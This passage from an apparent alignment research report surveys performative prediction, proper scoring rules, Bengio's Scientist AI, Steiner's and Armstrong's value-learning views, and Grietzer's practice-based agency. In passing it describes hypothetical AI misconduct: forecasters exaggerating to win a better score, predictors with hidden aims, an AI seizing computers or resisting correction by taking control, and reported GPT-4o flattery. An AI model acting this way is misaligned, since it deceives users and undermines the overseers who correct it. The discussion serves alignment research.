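- A model is performatively stable if, once its influence has taken effect, no other model would have a lower loss on the resulting data. The comparison holds that data fixed.

In the towns example, 0 and 1 are optimal and 0.5 is stable. Under the definitions at the start of this report, optimality is a global standard and stability is a local one.

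Developers often respond to changing data by retraining on it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how much the data can change for a given change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the towns example, ε is 0.6 and both γ and β are 2, so the distance shrinks to 0.6 of its previous size each year, as in the sequence that starts from 0.9.

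If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose all drivers stay at home when the forecast chance of a traffic jam is at least one half, and otherwise all set out and cause one. No forecast is stable, because each one produces the opposite result, so the retrained model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The forecast with the smallest squared error is 0.5, even though that forecast leads to no jam.

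They also prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L bounds how much the loss can differ between data points. This limit is small when people hardly react to the forecasts. In the towns example, however, the limit is 0.6 and the actual distance is 0.5, so the two aims can differ greatly within the limit.

Later work has made stable models easier to find. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) retrain on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. This method converges for a broader class of problems and was faster in their experiments. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), even when all the conditions hold, ordinary retraining would need infinitely many rounds to reach the stable point, so in practice developers stop when the changes become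 small.

A stable forecast is not necessarily good for the people it affects. In the towns example, retraining leads to a mass departure in half of these quarters, while publishing a forecast of zero would reduce that to a fifth. Neither standard determines whether the firm should publish an inaccurate figure for the sake of the towns, which is a question about values.

### Scoring rules and honesty

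In economics and statistics, the standard way to get honest forecasts is to use a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. Squared error, where smaller errors score better, is one such rule, and so is the logarithmic loss used to train language models. But the usual proof that these rules reward honesty assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the event.

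Strictly proper scoring rules make honesty the only best policy when a forecast doesn't affect the outcome, but Oesterheld and colleagues show that they can fail to do so when it does. For every such rule, they can construct a situation in which the only accurate forecast doesn't earn the best score. When they draw the relation between forecast and outcome at random from a wide class of smooth functions, the probability that an accurate forecast is also optimal is zero, except for forecasts at the very edge of the range.

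Squared error with two outcomes shows why. The expected error is p² − 2pq(p) + q(p). At a minimum between 0 and 1 its slope must be zero, which gives

p − q(p) = q′(p) · (p − ½)

where q′(p) is how strongly the chance responds to the forecast. The left side is the forecaster's inaccuracy. It is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or if p is exactly one half, and in the towns example p = ½ turns out to be the maximum of the error, not the minimum. When influence is positive, the formula makes the forecaster exaggerate, reporting figures further from one half than the truth.

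Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. In the towns example, the logarithmic loss rules out forecasts of 0 and 1, because a wrong forecast of either would incur an infinite loss. But the best forecasts under this rule are about 0.16 and 0.84, while the actual chances are then about 0.30 and 0.70, respectively.

For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues find scoring rules that bring the best report as close to the truth as one likes, if one knows a limit on the forecaster's influence. But these rules must penalize the same mistake very differently at different probabilities. With the influence from the towns example and an allowed inaccuracy of 0.01 on their measure, their formula penalizes a small mistake near two thirds more than a thousand times as heavily as the same mistake near one half. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this kind of unevenness.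 For three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the inaccuracy arbitrarily small.

They also simulated 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes. The optimal report was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists. These are toy cases in which the outcome depends linearly on the forecast, so the figure is weak evidence of how wrong a real forecaster would be.

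Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reaches the same negative conclusion for yes-or-no forecasts. He then adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate. This may work where auditors can do their job, but it needs more than a record of forecasts and outcomes.

A more promising approach changes how the system optimises. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest holding the outcome's probability fixed while choosing the forecast, then updating the probability and repeating. This procedure led the firm to 0.5, and it is very close to what Demski called a stop-gradient, where training improves the forecast but ignores its effect on the world. Forecasts that settle under this procedure are accurate. When several forecasts would be accurate, the one the system reaches depends on accidents such as the starting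 point, because the system doesn't select among them for a purpose.

That removes an incentive, but in the bank example an accident can still ruin the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that accuracy isn't the only thing that matters. They write that a very capable forecaster would ideally not think about influencing the world at all, or would at least choose good fixed points over bad ones. The second option requires someone to tell the forecaster which fixed points are good.

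### Do language models steer towards predictable text?

A language model could in principle reduce its error in the same way, by steering a conversation towards text that is easy to predict. Suppose people continue a certain prompt with a story 99 times in 100, and count upwards from one the other time. A hundred-word story might add 300 nats to the loss, at 3 nats per word. Counting adds about 4.6 nats for the unlikely start and almost nothing afterwards, so a system that minimised the total loss on its own writing would count every time.

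Pretraining gives a model no reason to steer toward text that is easier to predict. The next word in a training text is whatever the human author wrote, and the model's predictions don't change any of the words that come later. The model can gain a reason if developers later score whole replies or conversations that it wrote itself, because training can then credit an early word for what follows.

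To test for steering, researchers could give a model prompts like this one and compare how often it chooses the predictable branch with how often people do. They would have to draw each word at random according to the model's probabilities. If they always took the most probable word, the output might become repetitive for the reason Gao gave about essays, and the repetition could be mistaken for steering.

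There is little direct evidence on whether language models steer in this sense. The nearest case in the earlier sections is Cohen and colleagues' experiment, in which the teacher learned to say nothing. The teacher's early silent turns led the base model to predict more silence, so the teacher had made the behaviour that earned reward predictable as well.

This shows that a trained language model can steer a conversation when its training scores the whole conversation. It doesn't show that models trained only to predict the next word do so, since the teacher's reward came from the student's replies and its KL budget favored predictable text. If some models do steer conversations to make them more predictable, chatbots trained on complete replies seem more likely to do it than base models.

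### Scientist AI

The most ambitious current proposal for a system that only explains and predicts is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They think companies take a serious risk by building general-purpose agents, whether these learn by maximising rewards or by imitating people. Scientist AI, their alternative, would help scientists, check the actions of other AI systems, and assist with research on building more capable AI safely.

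The design has two parts. A world model produces theories of cause and effect that explain the data. Each theory gets a weight proportional to

2^(−length) · P(data | theory)

so that a theory counts for more if it is short and fits the evidence well. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. If two equally weighted theories give a new levee a 40 per cent and a zero per cent chance of flooding the village downstream, the answer is 20 per cent. A system that committed itself to one theory might report no danger at all.

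Scientist AI is also supposed to separate what is true from what people write. An ordinary language model learns to repeat the myth that knuckle cracking causes arthritis as often as its training texts do. The world model would instead treat those texts as events to explain. People might write this because it is true or because they heard it from their grandparents, and medical evidence would help decide between these explanations.

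Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals. They want to keep the intelligence, limit the actions to answering questions, and remove the goals. Several features of their proposed system are meant to keep goals out. Training uses fixed data and a fixed objective, so the system can't improve its score by changing the world. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. Every consistent question should also have a single correct probability, which leaves the system no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. More computing power should bring its answers closer to that probability.

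The bank run is a problem for this last claim, because three different published forecasts would be accurate. Bengio and colleagues recognise the danger and suggest asking hypothetical questions instead, such as how likely the event would be if nobody ever saw the answer. This restores a single answer, but publishing that answer can make it inaccurate. Suppose 30 per cent of the quarters would empty if the firm published nothing. The system correctly answers 0.3, and if the firm then publishes that figure, the actual chance rises to 0.38. The system has no reason to manipulate the residents, but its forecast is too low for a town that has read it. A second copy of the system could first judge whether revealing an answer would do harm.

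The guarantee of a unique answer applies only to a perfectly trained system. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real system might miss entire theories, and that as of 2025, the methods they hoped to use had worked only on short theories about particular subjects. Probability theory also gives no definite answer to a question whose assumptions contradict the data, so a hidden aim could influence the reply without making it less accurate.

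Bengio and colleagues also argue that theories with hidden aims will receive little weight. Ten extra bits of instructions reduce a theory's prior weight by a factor of 1,024, and planning uses computing power that the system needs for prediction. The penalty is real, but as with the programs that waited for an August flood, no amount of data counts against an aim that hasn't yet affected a prediction. They say that this threat needs more research.

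LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio set up to develop the idea, has since tried to make the case more formal. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training a model to please people teaches it to choose outputs based on their consequences. The central component, which LawZero now calls the Predictor, gets no such training. *AI Safety* (2026) calls this approach consequence-invariant training.

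*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues mathematically that a disinterested Predictor can honestly forecast what agents will do without being an agent itself. The Predictor's training statements are "epistemically contextualized", which roughly means that they separate what somebody claimed from what is true. The paper argues that safety and accuracy support each other, because the constraints that make the Predictor accurate also penalize coordinated deception.

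In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio added that predictors with aims of their own make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. This would be convincing if training picked more or less at random from the predictors that fit the data. But training favours some solutions over others, so it can still be likely to produce a rare kind of predictor if it tends towards that kind.

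### Who supplies the goals

A Predictor with no goals of its own can become part of a system that pursues one. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user might build such a system, deliberately or not, with a program that repeatedly queries the Predictor about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and includes the new observations in the next query. The combined system pursues the goal and keeps a record of its past actions, even though the Predictor still only answers questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also acknowledges that its guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the Predictor inside an agent.

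For the flood planner, the wrapper program could be very short. It queries the Predictor for the expected damage under each of a thousand plans and carries out the plan with the lowest forecast. Together, the two programs make up the global planner from the beginning of the report, with one forecasting and the other choosing.

An honest Predictor makes this planner safer in one respect. An ideal Bayesian predictor avoids the usual bias towards plans with overestimated results, because its estimate for each plan already accounts for its uncertainty. But a neural network that only approximates this ideal will still make some mistakes, and the wrapper's search will tend to find them.

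Truthful output doesn't help when the wrapper queries the Predictor about the wrong thing. The Predictor would correctly report that clearing the houses would leave no flood damage in the low-lying quarter. It would also truthfully report what the residents would lose if queried, but the wrapper only queries it about damage.

Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that a question, answer or action leads to harm and block anything above a set threshold. Where "harm" has several plausible meanings, it would average over them, so a plan could fail the check even if only some interpretations count it as harmful. They say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks. A guardrail is a sensible use for an honest forecaster, and it could catch the plan to clear the houses. But people who want an unrestrained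 agent can leave it out, and Bengio and colleagues say that laws and international treaties must accompany technical measures.

Bengio has since told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the same mathematics could be used to train an agent on top of the Predictor and give it similar guarantees. If that works, users would have less reason to build unsafe wrappers. Critics doubt that the approach would be so technically solid in practice and fear that it will arrive too late, given how fast and expensive progress at the leading companies has become.

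## Learning human preferences without assuming one true set of them

Bengio and colleagues' guardrail would average over several plausible meanings of "harm". That makes sense if one of the meanings is correct and the system doesn't know which. Charlie Steiner, who writes about how AI systems could learn human values, argues that there is no correct version of those values to be uncertain about in "Reducing Goodhart", a series of posts he began in 2021 and rewrote in 2022. If he is right, an AI that tries to learn what people want has no single global target.

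He starts from the fact that people are physical systems. To work out what a person wants from what she does, an observer first has to choose a way of describing her, and two descriptions can fit the same facts but give different answers. For example, two observers may agree on everything a reluctant addict has done, but one may describe her as wanting heroin and the other as wanting to be rid of it and repeatedly failing.

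Steiner doubts that preferences are basic, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating them that way. It argues for moving beyond several ideas, including that people roughly maximise a utility function and that rationality means maximising expected utility.

One reader suggested that Steiner was only restating the familiar idea that people have many preferences, which sometimes conflict. Steiner accepted the rewording but cautioned that he had in mind something like ten thousand overlapping descriptions, rather than a few dozen inner characters bargaining with each other. In his view, most of these descriptions are no more like characters than the various ways of describing a thermostat are.

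### Competent preferences

Steiner calls a preference competent if treating someone as an agent who has it helps predict her behaviour in a wide range of situations. His example is preferring two bananas to one. If a person's choice depends on the wording of the question, or on which arguments about bananas she read first, the preference is incompetent, even if she sincerely says she has it.

He suggests measuring competence as the number of bits a description saves in predicting choices, minus the number needed to state the description. Suppose Rosa chooses between one banana and two on 100 occasions. An observer who knows nothing about her tastes needs 100 bits to record her choices. If she takes two bananas 95 times, an observer who expects this needs only about 29 bits, a saving of 71. If the description takes 20 bits to state, the net saving is about 51. If she takes two bananas only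 55 times, the description saves less than one bit, which is fewer than it takes to state.

A preference can be competent even if Rosa never gets to satisfy it. Perhaps she has only ever been given one banana, but wanting two explains how she reacts. A competent preference also isn't necessarily an important one. She may be perfectly consistent about bananas but still confused about something she cares about deeply.

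The measure needs two restrictions. First, the description has to treat Rosa as an agent. Otherwise the best predictor would be a physical simulation of her body, and the observer might conclude that she wants to obey the laws of physics. Second, the description has to allow for human limits. Rosa could physically make some sequence of movements that would lead to a cure for cancer, but her failure to make them isn't evidence that she likes cancer.

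Steiner calls a preference one-sided when nearly all the good descriptions of it agree. For example, trainers once rewarded dolphins for each piece of litter the dolphins brought out of a pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard litter and tear it into smaller pieces. It is hard to make sense of what the trainers did unless they wanted a clean pool. Most well-known examples of over-optimisation involve one-sided preferences like this, so we can tell that something went wrong without asking what it means to want something.

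But an AI can't simply check its plans against everyone's competent preferences. Someone who wants both bacon and a slim figure has two such preferences, and no future will satisfy both. The problem is harder when a system learns to produce things people are bad at judging. By definition, nobody then has a competent preference against its output, yet Steiner still thinks something has gone wrong.

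### Absolute and relative Goodhart

The usual account of over-optimisation, as in LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law*, compares a proxy with the target it stands for. Steiner calls this Absolute Goodhart when the target is a person's fixed True Values. On this view, value learning looks close to hopeless, because the True Values are a single point, the AI's estimate of them is bound to be slightly off, and hard optimisation turns a slight error into a large one.

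His replacement, Relative Goodhart, compares one set of inferred values with others. If an AI pushes the world to be extremely good by one interpretation of what people want, the result will often be bad by other reasonable interpretations. He thinks this makes the problem more tractable, because researchers can at least hope to measure how far two models are from each other, while nobody can measure how far a model is from the True Values.

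A commenter objected that the original argument never depended on True Values existing. It assumed them to show that proxies are dangerous even in the best case. If True Values don't exist, the difficulty remains and may get worse. This objection seems correct, and Steiner himself says that the old arguments carry over, with "other models" in place of "True Values". But his version gives him a quantity that someone might be able to compute.

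### Dancing and sugar

Steiner illustrates the point by saying that he likes dancing and that he likes tasting sugar. "Like" means something different in each case. In the first, he is thinking of his life as a series of activities that fill parts of a day, such as dancing, playing computer games or taking the bus. In the second, he is thinking of it as a series of brief sensations, such as sweetness, the feel of sandpaper or a stretch of the back.

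Suppose an AI has built both models of Rosa from watching her ordinary weekends, and uses them to rate plans for Saturday. Both models score ordinary days between 0 and 10 (the numbers are invented), but scores can go above 10.

| Plan | Activity model | Sensation model | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work late | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Read at home | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Go dancing, then have cake | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 7 |
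| Stay in with a sweet taste that never fades | 0 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Dance for sixteen hours | 40 | 1 | 20.5 | 1 |

The models nearly agree on the first three plans, so an AI could use either. They disagree on the last two, which are unlike anything in Rosa's past. Each model has extended a pattern that held on normal days, either that more sweetness is better or that more dancing is better. An AI that maximised the sensation model, or the average of the two models, would keep her at home with the sugar.

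Rosa finds it obvious that she shouldn't give up dancing to taste sugar all day, but neither model contains this judgement. Steiner would call it a meta-preference, a preference about how others should model her, which of her desires should count and how to settle conflicts between them. Building a single, more detailed model that covers both activities and sensations wouldn't avoid the issue, because someone would still have to decide how much detail is right. With enough detail, anything Rosa did would count as what she wanted.

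Meta-preferences also explain why a process can be bad even if each decision looks defensible. Steiner imagines an AI that settles every close moral question in favour of whichever answer produces more paperclips. Since each question was evenly balanced, it is hard to object to any single answer.

### Staying where the models agree

Steiner especially cares about the meta-preference that an AI should keep the world within the range where reasonable models of people's preferences roughly agree, which he calls the models' domain of validity. Suppose an AI has ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate an unusual meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so an AI that chooses by average rating will serve that meal instead of one that all ten models rate 8.

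Steiner would give more weight to the pessimistic models, or lower the score when the models disagree. If the AI subtracts one standard deviation from the average, for example, the unusual meal scores about −198 and the ordinary one still scores 8.

If exactly one of the ten models were true, and each were equally likely to be, averaging would be the correct way to deal with the uncertainty. Steiner's advice therefore depends on his claim that no true model exists. A more conventional argument for caution is that curves fitted to the same data stay close together near the data but diverge elsewhere, so the highest prediction far from the data is probably an overestimate. A commenter pointed out that picking the highest estimate is still right if all the estimates are equally noisy. Steiner agreed, but replied that they aren't, because the models' predictions differ more the further one goes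 from the data.

This caution resembles that of Cohen and colleagues' imitator, whose guarantee holds only if its set of explanations includes the true one. Steiner's method can't have such a guarantee, because he denies that there is a true one. His method also depends on which models count as reasonable. If the AI always used the lowest rating, a single unusual model that rates everything at zero could rule out every plan. And if all the models omit the same consideration, their agreement is weak evidence that a plan is good.

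### Three approaches by Steiner's tests

Steiner asks whether other people's proposals respond to a broad range of human preferences, let people express meta-preferences, are conservative about pushing the world off-distribution, and avoid obvious harm. He doesn't offer his own design.

| Approach | Broad range of preferences | Meta-preferences | Caution off-distribution | Obvious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
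| Costly human supervision | Yes, given enough effort | Unclear | Mostly, through the supervisors | Avoids it while people understand the AI's actions |
| Limits on large effects | Not their purpose | Only in a narrow range | Yes, sometimes at a heavy cost | Little protection in familiar situations |
| Imitating human reasoning | Yes | A limited but important set | Yes, through human judgement | Somewhat better than humans |

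Costly supervision aims to make faking a good result harder for the AI than achieving one. For example, the dolphin trainers could have inspected the whole pool before handing out any fish. Steiner thinks this works, though slowly, as long as people understand what the AI is doing, and fails dramatically once they don't. In one experiment, people training a simulated robot to pick up a ball approved when it merely put its hand between the ball and the camera. Steiner is less sure about meta-preferences. Direct feedback might teach an AI to model its supervisors sensibly, as people with reasons, or it might never teach the kind of reasoning they would want it to use.

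Limits on large effects include quantilizers and penalties for side effects or for gaining power. Other methods would have to deal with harm in familiar situations. The work can't be divided this way for meta-preferences, because people can have preferences about how the whole AI works. People can easily adjust the settings of a given limit, but doing so can't turn it into a different kind of limit.

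He rates imitation highest, provided the system copies how people think and not only what they do, and then runs that thinking faster and for longer. But he fears that developers couldn't take this far before the whole system's behaviour stopped reflecting the values of its human-like parts. Yudkowsky had a similar doubt about many copies of a person working as a bureaucracy. An imitator meant to reason "better" than people also needs a standard for "better", which again comes from meta-preferences.

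### A scheme that refers to itself

An AI is supposed to use people's meta-preferences to choose how to model them, but it already needs a model to infer those meta-preferences from what people say and do. Steiner acknowledges this circularity and finds it acceptable. Every value learner must start with some assumptions, and even the decision to learn the values of humans rather than those of evolution can't be derived from data.

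It would be easier to agree with Steiner if learning from different starting points led to similar results, but he concedes that the result depends on the starting point. One of his own examples shows how badly this could turn out. A learner with a poor model of people may act unethically and then interpret their reactions as confirming its model. A learner with a good model would also see people react as it expected, so neither could tell from the feedback whether its model was good.

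People's statements about their own reasoning may not help much. In an earlier critique of a proposal by Stuart Armstrong, another value learning researcher, Steiner warned that people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI carried them out. Steiner's own scheme has this problem too.

Steiner says he has not sketched a solution to the alignment problem. He doesn't know how to find the agent-like models of people inside a large model of the world, how to compare preferences between models that divide the world up differently, or what kind of feedback the AI would need. The Saturday table put activities and sensations on the same scale, which assumes an answer to the second problem. Language models can easily state a meta-preference, but he thought it would be hard to get one to change how it models a person based on her description of how she wants to be modeled.

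### When every option is new

A commenter on the posts said that people have to trust their own future preferences in strange situations, and suggested building an AI that they could trust for similar reasons. Steiner replied that he wouldn't trust his own judgement in a strange situation, especially one that somebody had chosen in order to mislead him. He would want a trustworthy AI to examine such situations and then avoid them.

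In the last comment of the exchange, the commenter agreed about deliberately chosen cases but said that sometimes every option is off-distribution, because the future differs from the past, particularly if people want AI to invent new technology.

Steiner partly answers this in his posts. He cares about the range where models agree on what people want, which can include things that have never happened before. No engineer in the region has thought of the upstream storage basin, but it would give the residents dry houses in the streets where they grew up, and any reasonable model of what they want would probably rate that highly. His rule is less restrictive in this respect than staying close to past behaviour.

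The advice to avoid outcomes the models disagree about doesn't cover every case. Steiner asks how good it would be for someone to have their brain copied into software if the copying destroyed the brain. Similar people might disagree about this, and one person might answer differently after reading the same books in another order. If such a technology spread regardless of what the AI did, doing nothing would also lead to an outcome the models disagree about, so the advice would be useless.

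One critic of Steiner's earlier work suggested that the AI could construct cases on which reasonable models differ and ask people about them until only a few models were left. Steiner answered that people are unreliable on these questions. They may answer confidently about things they haven't thought through, or answer to protect their self-image. They can also agree on all everyday cases and still disagree widely about unfamiliar ones. Today, "keep me healthy" and "keep my organs in their present condition" call for much the same care. With better technology, someone with the first preference might happily become part machine, while someone with the second would refuse.

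Armstrong later takes up the same difficulty in a podcast episode, AXRP's *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), which describes concept extrapolation as extending a concept sensibly to different situations. Physicists had to do this with "mass" when they learned about special relativity, and an image classifier has to do it with "hot dog" when it is shown a new combination of sausage and bread. An AI that could do the same for "healthy" would have less need to stay in situations where the models already agree. Steiner doubts that concepts can be extended indefinitely, because he thinks the notion of human preferences breaks down in strange enough states of the world.

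### Armstrong's case for a utility function

Armstrong agrees with Steiner about much of this. He considers human preferences contradictory, incomplete and easy to manipulate, and he talks about constructing a person's values rather than discovering them. But the intended result of his earlier research agenda is a utility function.

The agenda begins with partial preferences, which are comparisons in a person's head between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich instead of poor. Short hypothetical questions would bring out more of these preferences without pushing the person towards new views. The AI would then extend each preference to all situations, weight it and add up the results, with meta-preferences raising or lowering the weights. The sum should produce compromises. For instance, someone with both kind and violent impulses might do charity work and play aggressive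 computer games.

He also wants to reduce the weight of preferences about extreme situations. A crude way would be to cap each of Rosa's ratings at 10. The endless sweet taste then averages 5, the sixteen hours of dancing 5.5, and the evening of dancing and cake still 7.5. So adding up preferences doesn't have to lead to the extremes that worry Steiner.

Armstrong wants a utility function mainly because it tends to remain stable when an agent can change itself. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one euro for each improvement. If it starts with A, it pays to swap A for C, C for B and B for A, and ends up where it began with three euros less. This gives it a reason to rewrite its own preferences if it can, and nobody can be sure what it will change them to. An agent that maximises a utility function usually has no such reason, because adopting a different function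 would lead to choices that are worse by its current one. Armstrong expects human preferences to become fixed before long anyway, and would rather start with something stable than let an unstable mixture change until it settles.

This is a good argument for consistency, but not for any particular utility function. A function that kept Rosa at home with the sugar would be just as stable. Armstrong accepts that his construction involves some arbitrary choices and hopes that any reasonable version would avoid disaster, partly because strong general preferences such as "don't kill everyone" would be in the sum. He gave this route to safe AI at least a 10 per cent chance.

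One reader of the agenda doubted that the extension step was close to possible. The reader valued the existence of positive conscious experiences but could not tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained any. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this.

Steiner liked the agenda more than most proposals but thought it relied too heavily on hand-designed parts. Image recognition improved when researchers stopped designing features and let large models learn them, and he suspected that value learning would improve the same way. He compared Armstrong to someone who draws a dam before learning how water and concrete behave. When the commenter on his posts asked how he and Armstrong differed, Steiner said he was less interested in building imperfect models of people with existing tools than in finding ways to learn their whole structure.

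The commenter then mentioned Armstrong's argument about stability, and Steiner did not reply. Steiner's own list of unsolved problems includes how an AI that plans using inferred human values could stay consistent once its actions can affect its own hardware.

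## Acting by the standards of a practice instead of toward a goal

Armstrong wanted a utility function because he expected any less consistent set of values to keep changing until it settled. Peli Grietzer, who works across AI alignment, philosophy and the humanities, thinks a different kind of agent is the stable one. In *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient in February 2026, he argues that rational people don't have final goals and that rational AIs shouldn't either. People act rationally, he says, when they fit their actions to practices such as mathematics, friendship or sport.

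People who act by the standards of a practice can still care about the future. A mathematician hopes mathematics will do well after her, and she tries to bring this about by doing good mathematics. Grietzer's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly". For example, someone who cares about kindness tries to make the world kinder by kind means.

### What makes something a practice

Grietzer defines a practice as a network of actions, dispositions to act, criteria for judging actions, and resources. In a practice, actions that score well by the criteria reliably cause more high-scoring actions later, with occasional exceptions. Flood engineering probably qualifies, because a careful survey improves the next engineer's design, and junior engineers who work on the survey learn to survey carefully.

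His main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who once tried to describe good mathematics. Tao listed many qualities, and a piece of work can have some without others. But he noticed that work that is good in one sense tends to lead to work that is good in the others. The best examples belong to a larger story that leads to more good mathematics. So Tao concluded that the quality of a piece of work also depends on the "global" question of how it fits with other work, by building on it or encouraging it.

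Suppose a referee is comparing two equally elegant proofs. One settles a curiosity, and the other introduces a method that three open problems seem to need. If she prefers the second for that reason, she is relying on a forecast about the whole field. By the definitions used so far, her standard is partly global, because it depends on what the proof will lead to. It is not purely global, because she counts only effects on mathematics and tries to influence the field only by judging proofs well.

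One could split her judgement into a score for individual results and a theory about which results cause others. Grietzer accepts that this may be possible but finds it artificial. He thinks that when a whole turns out to be useful to its parts, this is evidence that the whole is worth caring about, whereas he says people used to thinking in means and ends take it as a reason to value only the parts. For instance, people who defend quantum physics often mention the technology it made possible, without meaning that technology is the only reason to study it. This is a fair description of how people argue, but it doesn't prove that their reasoning is correct.

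The formula works only if the most excellent mathematical actions open to her are also roughly the ones that do most for future mathematics. Grietzer calls this the material efficacy condition, and he gives a case where it fails. A billionaire promises 100 billion dollars to mathematical research if Jacob Lurie, a leading mathematician, does some long division by hand. The most useful mathematics Lurie could do would then be trivial.

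### Why limit the means?

Grietzer cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's argument that scientists who each tried to maximise truth would end up spreading their beliefs by fraud, bribery and threats as well as by submitting papers. Each would be acting on a personal theory of where science ought to go, and some of those theories would be wrong. If scientists influence each other only through scientific work, the field can select the ideas that hold up without anyone knowing in advance which ones they are. Similarly, an engineer who fakes gauge readings because she is certain that the town needs a levee has bypassed the check that might have corrected her.

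He also doubts that the total excellence of a practice means much outside it. If Aristotle's philosophy is among the best ever written, should someone fill the universe with copies of classical Greece? The world in which every region holds the single best pattern has the same problem. A philosopher who tries to influence philosophy by writing good philosophy never has to answer this question, because she compares only possible futures of her own practice.

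For qualities such as honesty, which apply to every activity, Grietzer offers a first attempt at a decision rule. Each action a gets a rating x(a), and the agent maximises the sum of two functions, which one can write as

U(a) = f(x(a)) + g(E[X | a])

where X is the total rating of the agent's own future actions. Both functions have limits, and g has the tighter one. To see the effect, suppose that honesty runs from 0 to 10, that f(x) = x, and that g(X) = 3X/(X + 100), which never reaches 3. The flood planner has three reports to choose from (the numbers are invented).

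| Report | Honesty now | Expected future honesty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully candid | 9 | 100 | 10.5 |
| Leaves out one awkward detail and wins permission to publish all later reports in full | 8.5 | 400 | 10.9 |
| A lie that puts the planner in charge of every report in the region | 1 | 1,000,000 | 4.0 |

In this example, an agent that maximised total honesty would lie, while one following Grietzer's rule would pick the second report. Under the rule, no amount of future honesty could make up for losing three points of honesty now. The rule would be a local objective without g and a global one without f. In a footnote, Grietzer suggests adding a third term for the future honesty of other agents.

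The rule doesn't specify where the ratings come from. If the rater gives a 10 to a misleading report that sounds candid, the planner will write that report, just as a maximiser would. The limits on f and g restrain an agent that overvalues the future, but they don't help much with an agent that has the wrong idea of honesty.

### Would an AI mathematician seize computers?

An AI that promoted mathematics by every available means might take over the planet's computers to do more of it. Grietzer thinks the prospects are "good, but not simple" that an AI that promoted mathematics only mathematically would leave them alone. Such an AI would care about influencing the future only by contributing excellent mathematical work, so it would have no interest in bribing a journal.

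It is hard to say which actions count as part of doing mathematics. A mathematician picks up a pen, takes a bus to the office and perhaps buys amphetamines. An AI mathematician opens a programming console, searches for new papers and, possibly, "harvests Earth for compute". Each of these could be a step towards an excellent proof. Grietzer thinks a practice may have natural boundaries that separate its inner workings from outside interventions, but he accepts that every practice needs outside support.

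He therefore proposes support practices, which supply what another practice needs. His examples include coaching athletes, building offices for mathematicians and counseling couples. Each has its own standards. A good couples' therapist helps the relationship without taking it over, and a good fundraiser for a mathematics department gets money in ways that leave the mathematicians free to judge what is worth studying. If gathering resources is a separate practice, the AI can't justify taking computers merely because they help with proofs.

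This still doesn't protect people outside the arrangement. Grietzer's own counterexample is a therapist AI on Mars that looks after one couple's marriage very well, but strips the Earth for computing power to become a better therapist to them. He suggests that it should be stopped by virtues that apply to every practice, such as kindness, honesty and respect. He calls these adverbial practices because they concern how one does everything else.

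The essay doesn't establish that devotion to mathematics would make an AI safe, and Grietzer doesn't claim it does. Most of the protection comes from the virtues. The boundaries of mathematics may rule out bribing a journal, but the agent needs something like respect for other people to rule out seizing their computers, and it must have learned that respect correctly.

### Honesty and correction as practices

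Safety researchers want an early, capable AI to be corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or switch it off. Grietzer argues that this is awkward to express as a goal. An AI with the goal of being as corrigible as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to take control of the world, to stop people from later making it less corrigible. It might even replace humanity with beings it could more easily be corrigible toward.

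Rules have the opposite weakness. Many people suspect that a capable AI would find ways around rules such as "never lie" or "never refuse a direct order from the president". A rule against lying also gives the AI no reason to make itself understood.

An AI that treated corrigibility as a practice would try to stay correctable and help people oversee it, but only by corrigible means. Suppose people decide to make the AI less corrigible, and we score its options using the numbers from the honesty example. If it accepts the change, it scores 10 for corrigibility now and nothing afterwards. If it resists, it scores 0 now and at most 3 for all the corrigible behaviour it preserves, so it accepts. This seems to me the most attractive feature of the proposal, because the usual argument for resisting correction depends on the future outweighing the present.

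Grietzer also claims that practices last better than goals. Training, and competition more broadly, reinforce whatever succeeds, so if honest actions produce more honesty, each success strengthens the habit of acting honestly. He contrasts this with a government that promotes democracy by paying secret police to kill its enemies, with more money each time the police report finding one. This gives the police an incentive to keep finding enemies, and they may come to distort the government they serve. A system that rated all its parts for democratic conduct would never have rewarded the police.

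But this works only if honesty succeeds. When OpenAI added users' ratings to the training of GPT-4o, flattery evidently succeeded instead. Bad conduct can also sustain itself. An official who takes bribes has money to bribe others, who then expect bribes, so corruption spreads through corrupt acts. Grietzer concedes that some forms of "anti-excellence" can sustain themselves this way. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly argues that the architecture that makes stable virtue possible in an AI also makes stable vice possible. Someone therefore still has to decide whether a durable trait should last.

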